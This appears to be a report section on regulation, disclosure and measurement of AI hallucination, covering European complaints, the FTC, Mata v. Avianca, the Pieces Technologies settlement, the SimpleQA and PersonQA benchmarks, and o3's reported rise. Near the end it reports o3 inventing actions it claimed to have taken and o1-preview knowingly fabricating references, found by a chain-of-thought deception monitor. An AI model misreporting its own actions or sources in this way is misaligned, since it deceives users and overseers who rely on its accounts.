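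In December 2024 the Garante announced a €15 million fine against OpenAI. The violations it listed were an unreported data breach, the lack of a legal basis for training, poor information for users and missing age checks. It did not list inaccurate answers, although they had helped to start the case. It also sent the file to the Irish authority, which had become responsible for OpenAI, to examine any continuing infringements. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and said it would appeal.

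In April 2024 noyb, a privacy organisation in Vienna, raised accuracy more directly in a complaint to the Austrian data protection authority. It acted for a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong, the kind of error Kalai and colleagues later used to explain hallucination. OpenAI refused to correct or erase the date. It said it could block answers about the complainant only by blocking all information about them. noyb complained that ChatGPT guessed instead of indicating that it lacked the information, and asked the authority to investigate what OpenAI did to keep personal data accurate.

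A second complaint, filed in Norway in March 2025, concerned a more serious false claim. ChatGPT had told Arve Hjalmar Holmen, who had no criminal record, that he had murdered two of his sons. The same answer correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children. OpenAI had since connected ChatGPT to web search, and it no longer repeated the story, but noyb argued that the false data might still be inside the model.

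Lawyers disagree about whether a language model contains personal data that can be corrected. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in July 2024 that a model does not store personal data, so people can demand correction of what a chatbot writes but not of the model itself. On that view, OpenAI could comply by filtering the output, though noyb holds that a filter only hides the error. Published error rates would not resolve this disagreement, but they would show regulators whether such errors were rare or regular.

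### The FTC's demand to OpenAI

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a ban on unfair and deceptive business practices. In July 2023 it sent OpenAI a 20-page demand for records, according to The Star's *US FTC opens investigation into OpenAI over misleading statements* (2023). Such investigations are normally confidential, but The Washington Post obtained the document and published a redacted copy.

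Deception depends on the difference between what a company tells customers and what is true, so the FTC asked OpenAI about both. According to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Investigates Possible ChatGPT Harms*, it wanted every advertisement or public statement about the accuracy of OpenAI's products, every disclosure of their limitations, and any research into how well consumers understood them. OpenAI had published warnings, but no figures on consumers' understanding.

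The FTC also investigated harm to people's reputations. According to the law firm Mintz (2023), it asked OpenAI for its policies on statements about individuals, how it handled reports that a statement was false or disparaging, and what it had done to test for such statements. The Regulatory Review's *OpenAI Investigation Puts AI Companies on Notice* (2023) links these questions to hallucination and to a lawsuit filed in June 2023 by a Georgia radio host, whom ChatGPT had allegedly accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because ChatGPT had warned the user that its answers could be wrong.

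The FTC took some of the wording of its demand to OpenAI from the company's GPT-4 system card. ArentFox Schiff's *Leaked FTC Civil Investigative Demand to OpenAI Provides a Rare Preliminary View* notes that the agency asked for complaints about specific "safety challenges", using the card's list of risks, which begins with hallucinations. The card was of limited use, since the FTC still had to ask OpenAI privately for cases in which the listed risks had caused trouble.

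Complaints would have given the FTC examples of false statements about people, but not a rate. To calculate one, the agency would also have needed to know how many statements about people ChatGPT had made. Complaints would also have undercounted the false statements, because many victims would never have seen what the chatbot told someone else. A rate alone would not have proved deception either, since OpenAI had warned at launch that ChatGPT was "sometimes" wrong.

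A letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee also opposed the demand. It argued that Congress had not authorised the FTC to pursue harms caused by speech, and questioned whether the Constitution would allow Congress to do so. The FTC had announced no finding against OpenAI by the end of 2024. ArentFox Schiff point out that many FTC investigations end without enforcement, so we can't infer from the lack of a finding whether OpenAI's answers satisfied the agency. That October, the privacy group EPIC filed *In re OpenAI* (2024), a complaint asking the FTC to investigate the company.

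### Mata v. Avianca

Courts learned about fabricated citations from a routine injury claim that Roberto Mata brought against the airline Avianca in New York, saying that a metal serving cart had struck his knee. His lawyers filed a brief citing decisions that Avianca's lawyers could not find, because ChatGPT had fabricated them. One of Mata's lawyers, Steven Schwartz, had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real and received the answer that they were. In June 2023 Judge P. Kevin Castel fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000, mainly because they had kept defending the cases after the court questioned them.

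Castel only needed to know whether the decisions existed, which a search of legal databases could settle. Better documentation might have helped earlier. Schwartz said he had not known that ChatGPT could produce false content, although OpenAI had listed that limitation first in its launch post. This is a guess, but a published rate of invented citations might have been harder to overlook than a general warning.

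Some judges soon made rules for filings drafted with AI. At the end of May 2023, days after newspapers reported the Avianca filing, Brantley Starr, a federal judge in Texas, began requiring lawyers to certify that a person had checked any text drafted by AI. One reason he gave was that AI invents quotes and citations. The order placed no requirements on AI developers.

### Texas and the 1-in-100,000 claim

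Pieces Technologies, a company in Dallas, sells software that drafts summaries of hospital patients' conditions and treatment for doctors and nurses. Unlike OpenAI, Pieces advertised hallucination rates for this closed-domain task. Healthcare Dive reports that the company claimed a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 in 100,000, which equals 0.001%.

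On 18 September 2024, Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton announced a settlement with Pieces. His office said in a press release that the company's metrics were "likely inaccurate" and might have deceived hospitals about the product's accuracy and safety (Texas Attorney General, 2024). At least four major Texas hospitals were sending Pieces patient data in real time. The state relied on an ordinary consumer protection law from 1973 that bans misleading claims about a service.

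To judge the claim, Texas had to find out what Pieces had counted and how. In an earlier announcement, Pieces Technologies (2023) reported a severe hallucination rate of less than 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000, after more than a million summaries. The announcement's opening lines gave the same rate as "<.001", without a percent sign. The rate that Texas challenged was a hundred times lower. Pieces may have improved its software that much, since its chief executive had said it was on track for less than one error in a million summaries. It may also have changed its definition or method, or someone may have added a percent sign to the old number. The public accounts of the settlement don't explain the difference.

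Pieces had produced more than 5.4 million summaries by September 2024, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. At that volume, a severe hallucination rate of 1 in 1,000 would mean about 5,400 affected summaries, compared with about 54 at a rate of 1 in 100,000.

Even with the percent sign in the right place, a reader would need to know several things before relying on the figure:

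- **Severity.** Suppose that 2,000 of 100,000 summaries contain an invented detail, and reviewers class one of those details as severe. The hallucination rate is 2%, and the severe hallucination rate is 0.001%.
- **The unit.** The chief executive spoke of errors per summary, but the phrase "<1 per 100,000" has no unit. If it meant individual statements, and a summary had 50 of them, about one summary in 2,000 would contain a severe hallucination.
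- **Detection.** A company spokesperson told Healthcare Dive that the system picked random summaries, an "adversarial AI" flagged any that might contain a severe hallucination, and a physician reviewed those. If the physicians saw only flagged summaries, the count left out everything the AI missed. An AI that caught one severe hallucination in five would turn a true rate of 1 in 20,000 into a measured rate of 1 in 100,000.
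- **Correction.** The physicians also fixed the errors they found. A rate calculated before their corrections describes the software, while a rate calculated afterwards describes the software and its supervisors together.

The sample must also be very large. If the true rate is p, the chance of finding no severe hallucinations in n random summaries is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 1 in 100,000, that chance falls to 5% only when n reaches about 300,000. Pieces would have had to check about that many summaries, using a method that missed no severe hallucinations, and find none before it could claim a lower rate with 95% confidence. It had produced enough summaries for this test, but the accounts of the case don't include the number it reviewed.

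Pieces gave Texas information that it had not put in its advertisements. Its spokesperson said the state's investigation included an interview and extensive documents on the classification system, metrics, supporting evidence and calculations. Paxton's office did not answer Healthcare Dive's question about how it had conducted the investigation. The office's announcement contains no corrected rate, so hospitals learned that the state distrusted the figure but not what figure to use instead.

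The agreement requires Pieces to disclose "the meaning or definition" of any metric it advertises and the procedure it used to calculate it, as quoted in Law360's *Takeaways From Texas AG’s Novel AI Health Settlement* (2024). Pieces can instead hire an independent auditor whose findings support the claim, according to WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General’s Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024). The audit option protects trade secrets, but hospitals must then trust the auditor's choice of definition.

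Whether or not it advertises a rate, Pieces must also give current and future customers documentation that covers the kinds of data and models used in training, the product's intended purpose, its known or reasonably knowable limitations, and the risk that an inaccurate output could injure a patient. Goodwin's *Texas AG Reaches First-of-Its-Kind Settlement With Healthcare AI Company* (2024) adds that customers must get whatever else they need to understand the output and monitor inaccuracies. These disclosures resemble a model card, but the state can enforce them. Pieces must answer the attorney general's questions about compliance within 30 days, according to Privacy World's *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm Over False Claims* (2024).

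Pieces paid no penalty under the five-year agreement, although the law allows up to $10,000 per violation. The company told HIPAA Journal that it "vigorously denies any wrongdoing" and believed it had stated its hallucination rate accurately. Legal Newsline's *AI company disputes AG Paxton's press release over agreement* (2024) reports that Pieces also accused Paxton's office of misrepresenting the agreement, which dealt only with how the company reported hallucination rates and did not mention the safety of its products. The company added that it had spent years building its own system for classifying hallucinations in hospital summaries because no industry-wide one existed.

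That defence is partly reasonable, because a company can't follow a standard that doesn't exist, and a rate can be accurate under its own definition. But the lack of a standard made it more important to publish the definition, because a hospital could not guess what "severe" meant. The settlement doesn't establish that the advertised rate was false, since no court ruled on it and Pieces admitted nothing.

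The case is documented to have affected only one company. Law firms presented the terms as a guide for other companies, and Goodwin observed that states could regulate AI under existing consumer law without passing new statutes. But cases like this one could also make vague warnings safer for developers than numbers, because a regulator cannot challenge a rate that was never published.

### Scoring what developers disclose

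Researchers at Stanford, MIT and Princeton tried to push developers toward disclosure by publishing comparisons. Their Foundation Model Transparency Index, first released in October 2023, scored ten developers of foundation models, the large models on which other companies build products. It used 100 yes-or-no indicators, covering subjects from training data to the model's effects on users. The item-by-item record of OpenAI's disclosures about GPT-4 comes from this index.

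Several of the index's indicators bear on hallucination. Three cover whether a developer describes its model's limitations, demonstrates them, and lets third parties evaluate them. Another covers whether it has measured unintentional harms, among which the index includes problems with factuality, and reported the results by the time of release. For a related indicator, outsiders must be able to reproduce those measurements, so the developer must publish the test data or describe it well enough for someone else to build a close substitute, and must explain the procedure in enough detail to resolve any difference in results. OpenAI's GPT-4 factuality tests would not have met that standard.

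In 2023, developers earned 60% of the available points for limitations but only 24% of those for risks, the group that includes measured harms and reproducible tests. Stating that a model may produce falsehoods is much easier than counting how often it does. The table shows total scores out of 100 for the five largest companies that appeared in both the 2023 and May 2024 editions.

| Developer | 2023 | 2024 |
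|---|---|---|
| Meta | 54 | 60 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 |
| Google | 40 | 47 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 |
| Average of all developers scored | 37 | 58 |

The averages cover different groups, because the second edition scored 14 developers. The method also changed. In 2023 the researchers searched for public information themselves, but in 2024 they asked each developer for a report and then published it. Developers each disclosed previously nonpublic information on an average of about 17 indicators. This is good evidence that the exercise drew out new facts, though part of the higher score may come from developers pointing to information the researchers would otherwise have missed.

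The index measures whether a developer disclosed something, not whether its model is truthful. A company that published a reproducible test with a 60% error rate would earn the same points as one with a 2% error rate. A developer can also score high without publishing any figures on false statements, because it earns points for disclosing its licence, its usage policy and the size of its model.

In December 2023, US Representatives Don Beyer and Anna Eshoo introduced the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, which would have directed the FTC to set rules on what developers of widely used models must disclose to the agency and the public. The subjects included training data, known limitations, and how models performed in tests for inaccurate or harmful answers on matters such as health, elections and loans. The bill left the details to the FTC, including whether a statement like "19 percentage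 points better than the last model" was enough. It lapsed in January 2025 without a House vote.

In July 2024, the standards agency NIST published voluntary guidance called the Generative AI Profile (NIST AI 600-1). It lists confabulation among twelve risks and defines it as the production of "confidently stated but erroneous or false content" that may mislead users. The definition also covers output that departs from the user's input or contradicts the model's earlier output in the same conversation, so it includes both open-domain and closed-domain errors. It seems to exclude wrong answers that clearly express doubt.

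NIST's suggestions address several weaknesses in developers' early reports. NIST advises organisations to check claims about a model's abilities with empirically validated methods, to avoid generalising from narrow or anecdotal tests, and to verify the sources and citations in a model's output both before and after release. Schwartz's brief would have failed the last check. But the profile does not prescribe a formula, a set of questions or a minimum sample, and no company has to follow it. In late 2024, two vendors of summarisation products could both tell a hospital that they followed NIST's guidance, yet one might report its rate per summary and the other per statement.

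## Short factual questions and the rise reported for o3, 2024 to 2025

In September 2024, OpenAI published a table of hallucination rates in the system card for its o1-preview model. It published similar tables for several later models, based mostly on two sets of short questions: SimpleQA, which it released publicly, and PersonQA, which it kept private. In April 2025, OpenAI reported that the PersonQA hallucination rate had doubled from o1 to its successor, o3. Newspapers concluded that hallucinations were getting worse, but o3 also answered many questions that o1 had left unanswered, which may explain much of the rise.

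### How OpenAI wrote and checked SimpleQA

In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) avoided the difficulty of grading long answers by collecting 4,326 questions with one short answer each. This team was at OpenAI and is separate from the Google team that built SAFE. One question asks who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno), and another asks for the date on which a Carrie Underwood album went gold.

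Each question had to pass three steps:

1. A trainer, hired to write and label data, writes a question and its answer and links to a web page that supports it. The answer must be the only correct one, must not change over time, and must have been available by the end of 2023.
2. Four OpenAI models answer the question. The trainer grades them and discards the question unless at least one model is wrong.
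3. A second trainer answers without seeing the first trainer's answer. OpenAI keeps the question only if the two answers match and the trainers' sources include at least two different websites.

A third trainer then answered 1,000 of the finished questions, and an automatic grader marked 56 of the answers wrong. The team found that 15 of these were the grader's mistakes and 13 were the trainer's, which left 28 faulty questions. One kind of faulty question asked for the distance between two cities without specifying driving or flying. Wei and colleagues put the error rate of the whole set at around 3%, so even a perfect model would score about 97%.

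Because of the second step, a SimpleQA score can't be used to estimate errors in ordinary use. For most of the project, all four models were versions of GPT-4. If their errors were independent, a question that each model had a 90% chance of answering correctly would survive 34% of the time (1 − 0.9⁴, the chance that at least one model got it wrong), while a question that each had a 50% chance of answering correctly would survive 94% of the time. The filter therefore removed most of the easy questions. Anthropic's Claude models also scored low, so the questions were probably hard for everyone, rather than unfairly hard for OpenAI's models because of the filter.

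A version of ChatGPT grades each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. A response that contradicts the correct answer is graded incorrect even if the contradiction is hedged. For example, one question asks which Dutch player scored in open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup. A response that names Wout Weghorst, the right answer, but adds that van Dijk may have scored too is incorrect. Wei and colleagues read 300 graded responses and disagreed with the grader on two, though they did not formally study the grader's accuracy.

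| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Not attempted | F-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 60.8% | 1.0% | 38.4% |
| o1-preview | 42.7% | 48.1% | 9.2% | 44.8% |
| o1-mini | 8.1% | 63.4% | 28.5% | 9.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9% | 36.1% | 35.0% | 35.0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 5.1% | 19.6% | 75.3% | 8.2% |

OpenAI's single summary figure, the F-score, is the harmonic mean of accuracy on all questions and accuracy on attempted ones, or 2C / (N + C + W), where N is the number of questions, C the number of correct answers and W the number of wrong ones. GPT-4o scores slightly higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet on this measure, although it gave far more wrong answers. An extra guess with probability p of being right adds 2p to the numerator on average and 1 to the denominator, so it tends to raise the score whenever p is more than half the current F-score. For GPT-4o, that means any guess with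 a better than 19% chance of being right.

Wei and colleagues acknowledged that the F-score can reward guessing, and suggested using a score that subtracts points for wrong answers instead. With a penalty of nine points per wrong answer, a model scores above zero only if more than 90% of its attempted answers are correct, and none of the eight models they tested came close to that.

They also used the questions to test calibration. Models that stated a percentage confidence in their answers consistently overstated it. Repeating each question 100 times gave a better guide to accuracy. The more often a model gave its most common answer, the more likely that answer was to be right, and for o1-preview the frequency roughly matched the accuracy. The repeated answers therefore contained usable information about the models' uncertainty, even though GPT-4o almost never declined to answer.

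### What SimpleQA leaves out

Wei and colleagues left open whether a model that answers short questions correctly also writes accurate long answers. Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025), in *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, tested this by asking 16 models for the same facts both separately and as part of a longer request. They found that the two kinds of answer systematically disagreed. A model might, for example, give Einstein's date of birth correctly when asked only for that, but get it wrong in an account of his life. In long answers, a fact tended to be correct more often when the facts before it were correct. A better SimpleQA score is therefore weak evidence that a model will write a more accurate biography or legal memo.

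SimpleQA's questions are in English, and another team built *Chinese SimpleQA* (2024) to test more than 40 models in Chinese. A third of the original set's answers are dates. Wikipedia was a source for about 3,500 of the questions, so a score shows little about how well a model knows facts that Wikipedia doesn't cover. Researchers at Google later found wrong labels, skewed topics and repeated questions in the set, and released a cleaned version with 1,000 questions (Haas, Yona and colleagues, *SimpleQA Verified*, 2025).

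### From BirthdayFacts to PersonQA

OpenAI was using SimpleQA before it published the paper. In the o1-preview card, OpenAI (2024) reported results on SimpleQA and two unpublished tests. One unpublished test, BirthdayFacts, measured how often a model guessed a person's birthday wrong, the same error as in noyb's Austrian complaint. GPT-4o did so 45% of the time and o1-preview 32%. The other asked for open-ended text, such as a biography, and counted the false statements in it. The average count fell only from 0.82 for GPT-4o to 0.78 for o1-preview.

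OpenAI concluded that o1-preview hallucinated less than GPT-4o on these tests, but added that it had received anecdotal feedback to the contrary. This was a useful warning that the scores might not match what users were seeing. OpenAI's outside testers also found o1-preview's detailed answers more convincing in some fields, a danger OpenAI had already described for GPT-4.

When OpenAI (2024) updated the card in December for the full version of o1, it removed the admission about users' feedback and replaced BirthdayFacts and the open-ended test with PersonQA, which it described as "questions and publicly available facts about people". It didn't disclose how many questions PersonQA contained, how it had chosen the people or how it graded the answers. Regulators who had asked about false statements on individuals now had a figure but couldn't tell whether it covered private citizens like Arve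 Hjalmar Holmen or only celebrities.

The table gives the PersonQA results from four system cards. The last two columns are calculated assuming that both published figures are shares of all questions.

| Model | Card | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Unanswered | Wrong among attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | December 2024 | 50% | 30% | 20% | 38% |
| GPT-4o-mini | December 2024 | 28% | 52% | 20% | 65% |
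| o1-mini | December 2024 | 20% | 27% | 53% | 57% |
| o1 | December 2024 | 55% | 20% | 25% | 27% |
| o3-mini | January 2025 | 22% | 15% | 64% | 41% |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 78% | 19% | 3% | 20% |
| o1 | April 2025 | 47% | 16% | 37% | 25% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 59% | 33% | 8% | 36% |
| o4-mini | April 2025 | 36% | 48% | 16% | 57% |

o3-mini had the lowest hallucination rate but also one of the lowest shares of correct answers. In its card, OpenAI (2025) described its performance as on par with or better than that of GPT-4o and o1-mini, but the column in the table is for the smaller GPT-4o-mini, not GPT-4o. Even GPT-4o-mini answered more questions correctly than o3-mini. If the assumption about denominators is right, o3-mini's hallucination rate was low because it left nearly two-thirds of the questions unanswered.

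On SimpleQA, o3-mini left a smaller share of questions unanswered. OpenAI's launch post *Introducing GPT-4.5* reports an accuracy of 15% and a hallucination rate of 80.3% for the model, which leaves under 5% of questions unanswered. Its hallucination rate on OpenAI's other question set was 15%.

GPT-4.5 answered 62.5% of SimpleQA questions correctly and 37.1% incorrectly, so it hardly ever abstained, and its lower hallucination rate came from answering more questions correctly. NZCity's *OpenAI claims its newest chatbot GPT-4.5 should 'hallucinate less'* (2025) pointed out that OpenAI's claim of fewer hallucinations rested on a measurement system the company had devised itself. OpenAI had published the SimpleQA questions, so others could at least repeat that part of the measurement.

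The PersonQA comparison in the launch version of the GPT-4.5 card (OpenAI, 2025) appears to contain a copying error. It gave GPT-4o an accuracy of 28% and a hallucination rate of 52%, but the December card had listed those figures for GPT-4o-mini and given GPT-4o 50% and 30%. Outsiders could spot the mistake only because the earlier card contained the same pair of numbers. The error made GPT-4.5's hallucination rate look 33 percentage points lower than GPT-4o's, instead of 11. The newsletter *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 Goes Big* repeated the 52% figure. In April, Techzine's *New OpenAI models hallucinate more often than their predecessors* cited the same card for a rate of 30%, so OpenAI had probably corrected it by then.

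### The April 2025 PersonQA table

OpenAI released o3 and a smaller model, o4-mini, on 16 April 2025. Both are reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. In the models' joint system card, OpenAI (2025) reported PersonQA hallucination rates of 33% for o3 and 48% for o4-mini, compared with 16% for o1.

If both figures are shares of all questions, o1 left 37 of every 100 questions unanswered and o3 left only 8. Compared with o1, o3 gave 12 more correct answers and 17 more wrong ones. If o3 did exactly as well as o1 on the 63 questions that o1 attempted, it got 12 of the 29 additional questions right, and the entire rise came from answering more. Alternatively, o3 may have done worse on some questions that o1 answered correctly. The totals alone can't settle this, but OpenAI could have done so by publishing both models' results on each question.

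Whether o3 was the worse model depends on how much harm an error does. Its net score was 26%, slightly below o1's 31%, because its extra answers were wrong more often than right. A user who checks every answer might still prefer o3 because it supplies more correct facts, but o1 would be better for writing about real people when nobody checks the output.

These calculations depend on the denominator, which OpenAI left unclear. It wrote in the card that PersonQA measures "the model's accuracy on attempted answers". If the accuracy and hallucination rates were both shares of attempted answers, they would add up to about 100%, but o1's add up to 63%, so at least one must have a different denominator.

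OpenAI probably calculated PersonQA's hallucination rate as the share of all questions that a model answered wrongly, rather than the share of those it attempted. On SimpleQA, Wei and colleagues found that o1-mini was wrong on 63% of all questions and 89% of those it attempted. OpenAI's December card gave the model a SimpleQA hallucination rate of 60%, which is close to the first figure. OpenAI's later summary of the paper by Kalai and colleagues also equated the hallucination rate with the share of all answers that were wrong.

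Suppose instead that the PersonQA hallucination rate is the share of attempted answers that were wrong, and accuracy is the share of all questions answered correctly. Then o1 would have left about 44% of questions unanswered and o3 about 12%, so o3 would also have attempted many more questions on this reading. But wrong answers would have risen much more steeply, from about 9% to 29% of all questions.

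The comparison also depends on which o1 results are used as the baseline. OpenAI reported an accuracy of 55% and a hallucination rate of 20% for o1 in December, but 47% and 16% in April. It explained that comparison figures came from the latest versions of live models and "may vary slightly", but the 8-point difference in accuracy is large relative to o3's 12-point advantage over the April figure. Measured against the December version, o3 gave only 4 more correct answers per 100 instead of 12, and 13 more wrong ones instead of 17. The hallucination rate would have risen by about two-thirds instead of doubling, but each additional correct answer would have come with more additional wrong ones.

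OpenAI said that o3 "tends to make more claims overall", which led to more accurate claims and more inaccurate ones. This describes the results in the table but doesn't explain why a newer model abstains less often, and OpenAI said it needed more research to understand the cause. It attributed o4-mini's results to size, because smaller models know less about the world. Size explains the low accuracy but not the errors, since a model that knows less can also decline to answer more often, as the equally small o3-mini had done three months earlier.

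The rise was smaller on SimpleQA, where the hallucination rate went from 44% for o1 to 51% for o3. Judging by these figures, o3 answered almost every question, giving 2 more correct answers per 100 than o1 and 7 more wrong ones. A passage copied from the original card on 21 April contains only the PersonQA results, so OpenAI must have added the SimpleQA results later without changing the cover date. OpenAI's current web copy of the card gives a publication date of 1 March 2024, more than a year before the models came out.

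### Headlines about the rise

The New York Times drew a general conclusion in an article that The Star ran as *AI is getting more powerful, but its hallucinations are getting worse* (2025). The article opens with a support bot for the programming tool Cursor, which told customers they could not use the product on more than one computer. No such policy existed, and some customers cancelled their accounts. The case shows how an invented answer can hurt a business, but a single case is not evidence that hallucinations are getting worse.

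TechSpot called the results a reversal of years of falling hallucination rates. On PersonQA, o3's 33% was higher than the rates for o1 and GPT-4.5, but it was close to GPT-4o's 30%, and o3 answered more questions correctly than GPT-4o. Techzine described o4-mini's 48% as "almost half the time", but that figure comes from a test that OpenAI designed to elicit hallucinations and does not describe o4-mini's answers in general. A monitor run by the OECD classed the reported rise as an "AI Hazard" in *OpenAI's New ChatGPT Models Show Elevated Hallucination Risks* (2025), on the grounds that higher rates could plausibly cause harm, though it had recorded none.

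OpenAI's spokeswoman Gaby Raila replied that hallucinations were "not inherently more prevalent in reasoning models", according to the text of the Times article in the AI Incident Database. OpenAI's earlier system cards support this claim, since o1 had a lower rate than GPT-4o on both tests. Raila added that the company was working to reduce the higher rates in o3 and o4-mini.

An interviewee in Axios' *Why AI is still making things up* (2025) disputed the Times' reading on other grounds. He argued that models like o3 hallucinate more because they guess repeatedly until they reach a satisfactory answer, taking "more swings at the plate". This fits the drop in unanswered questions. But a user sees only the final answer, and a model could make many guesses in its chain of thought and still reply that it doesn't know.

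In *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card*, a blog post named after the document, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) wrote that, as far as he could tell, OpenAI had shared no further details of PersonQA. He found the rise from 16% to 33% interesting, but doubted that it justified dozens of headlines about o3 and o4-mini. His doubt was sensible, because nobody outside OpenAI could calculate a margin of error without knowing the number of questions. Nor could they check whether the o3 answers marked wrong were really wrong without seeing the questions. SimpleQA's questions are public, and there are 4,326 of them, which gives a score near 50% a margin of error of about 1.5 points either way. The rise on that test, though smaller, is therefore better established.

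### Actions that o3 claimed to have taken

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab that had tested o3 before its release, reported a kind of falsehood that neither question set could detect. The model often made up actions it had supposedly taken to carry out a request, and defended them when users challenged it. In one case, which TechSpot relayed from TechCrunch, o3 claimed to have run code on a 2021 MacBook Pro "outside of ChatGPT" and copied the results into its answer, though it had no way to do this.

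A false account of how the model got an answer can be more harmful than a wrong date. A user who reads that a program has checked a calculation has less reason to check it again. SimpleQA would mark a response containing such an account correct if the final answer was right, because its grader only compares that answer with the reference.

Transluce researcher Neil Chowdhury suggested to TechCrunch that the reinforcement learning used for the o-series might amplify problems that standard post-training reduces but doesn't eliminate. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for outputs that score well. The hypothesis is plausible, since a reward for the right final answer gives a model no reason to describe its method honestly, but Transluce had not shown it to be true. Its researchers had also searched deliberately for invented actions, so their examples don't show how often ordinary users encountered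 one.

OpenAI had found related behaviour in o1-preview. For the model's September 2024 system card, it had GPT-4o check the chains of thought and final answers for about 100,000 artificial prompts for deception, and GPT-4o flagged 0.79% of the responses. Almost half of these, or 0.38% of all responses, were what OpenAI called intentional hallucinations, in which the chain of thought showed signs that the model was aware its answer was false. They occurred mainly when users asked for references. In one conversation about brownie recipes, the model noted that it couldn't retrieve web addresses and should therefore "format plausible ones", then listed a dozen sources that didn't exist. OpenAI reported a lower rate of 0.04% for the full version of o1, but published no such figure for o3 in its hallucination table.

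### Models released before their cards, or without one

OpenAI published o3's figures on the day it released the model. Google, by contrast, had launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a model card, while calling it its most capable model yet. Nolan and Kahn (2025) reported in Fortune that critics saw this as a breach of promises Google had made to the US government and at an international summit. According to Transformer's *Google breaks its promises*, those promises included publicly reporting a model's capabilities and limitations.

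Google published its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) on 16 April, about three weeks after releasing the model. In the card, the company said a detailed technical report would follow once the 2.5 series was generally available. Gülen explains in *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin* (2025) that Google publishes such reports only for models it considers past the experimental stage. That is a weak reason for waiting, because people were already using the model, and its errors could mislead them whether or not Google called it a preview. Fortune reported that Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the six-page card "meager".

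In August, British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of a breach of trust over the delay. Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025) includes the company's reply that it was keeping its public commitments and that the UK's AI Security Institute and other outside testers had examined Gemini 2.5. Such tests, however thorough, were of little use to people who couldn't read the results.

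OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to software developers on 14 April without a system card. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" and wouldn't get a separate card (*OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report*, 2025). Seven weeks earlier, OpenAI had published a card with a hallucination table for GPT-4.5, even though that card also called the model "not a frontier model".

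Even without the missing cards, anyone with access to Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-4.1 could test them on the SimpleQA questions. But only OpenAI could run PersonQA, so outsiders could not find out whether GPT-4.1 shared o3's higher hallucination rate on questions about people. They also could not find out from Google whether Gemini 2.5 Pro had improved on the rates of inaccuracy, attribution and hedging that the company had published for Gemini 1.0. For the first three weeks, Transformer noted, they could not tell whether Google had done any safety evaluations.

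Engadget's *OpenAI promises greater transparency on model hallucinations and harmful content* describes how OpenAI filled part of the gap in May with a web page of test results that it promised to update. VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4.1 and 4.1 mini to ChatGPT* reported that safety scores for GPT-4.1 became available about a month after its release, when OpenAI added the model to ChatGPT. According to eWeek, accuracy scores on the new page ranged from 9% to 59% for SimpleQA and from 17% to 70% for PersonQA. GPT-4.5 had scored higher on both tests at launch, with 62.5% and 78%, so OpenAI had either left that model out or measured it again with lower results. The page, OpenAI's *Evaluations hub*, still described both tests as measuring accuracy on "attempted answers".

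## Penalties for wrong guesses, 2025 to 2026

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini answered questions that earlier models did not answer, and got many of them wrong. In September 2025, Kalai and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, blamed such guessing on how the field scores its tests. They asked benchmark authors to deduct points for wrong answers. Artificial Analysis launched a benchmark with such a penalty that November, and Anthropic adopted a similar score in its system cards.

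### GPT-5's SimpleQA results

To illustrate the problem, Kalai and colleagues used the GPT-5 system card's results for two small models on SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of short factual questions.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |

The older o4-mini scored two percentage points higher on accuracy than its successor, gpt-5-thinking-mini. Out of every 100 questions, o4-mini attempted 51 more, getting 2 more right and 49 more wrong. If a wrong answer does at least a twentieth as much harm as a correct one does good, gpt-5-thinking-mini is the better model, though a leaderboard that ranks by accuracy would still place it below o4-mini.

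OpenAI had not reported o3's abstentions on PersonQA, so readers had to infer them. Here it published the shares of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions, so readers can calculate whichever measure they prefer.

### Facts that appear once in training

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the version of the paper that Nature published in April, explains in more detail why pretrained models get rare facts wrong. To estimate how many birthdays are missing from a model's training data, the paper uses a method that goes back to Alan Turing. The share of items in a sample that occur exactly once is a good estimate of the chance that the next item will be new. If a birdwatcher has seen 100 birds, and 20 of them were the only one of their species, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about one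 in five.

In the same way, if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, about a fifth of similar questions will concern birthdays that the text never mentioned. A model might well memorise a date that it read once, but if it answers a question about one it never read, it has a 1 in 365 chance of being right.

The theorem for such arbitrary facts says that, with at least 99% probability,

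err ≥ sr − 2/min|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

The model's error rate is err, and sr is the share of training facts that appear exactly once. |E| is the number of possible wrong answers to a question (364 for a birthday), N is the number of training examples, and δ is miscalibration, as in the earlier bound. If sr is 20% and N is 100 million, the two middle terms are 0.5% and 1.5%, so a well-calibrated model must have an error rate of at least about 18%. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model can have an error rate close to sr, so the bound can't be made much stricter.

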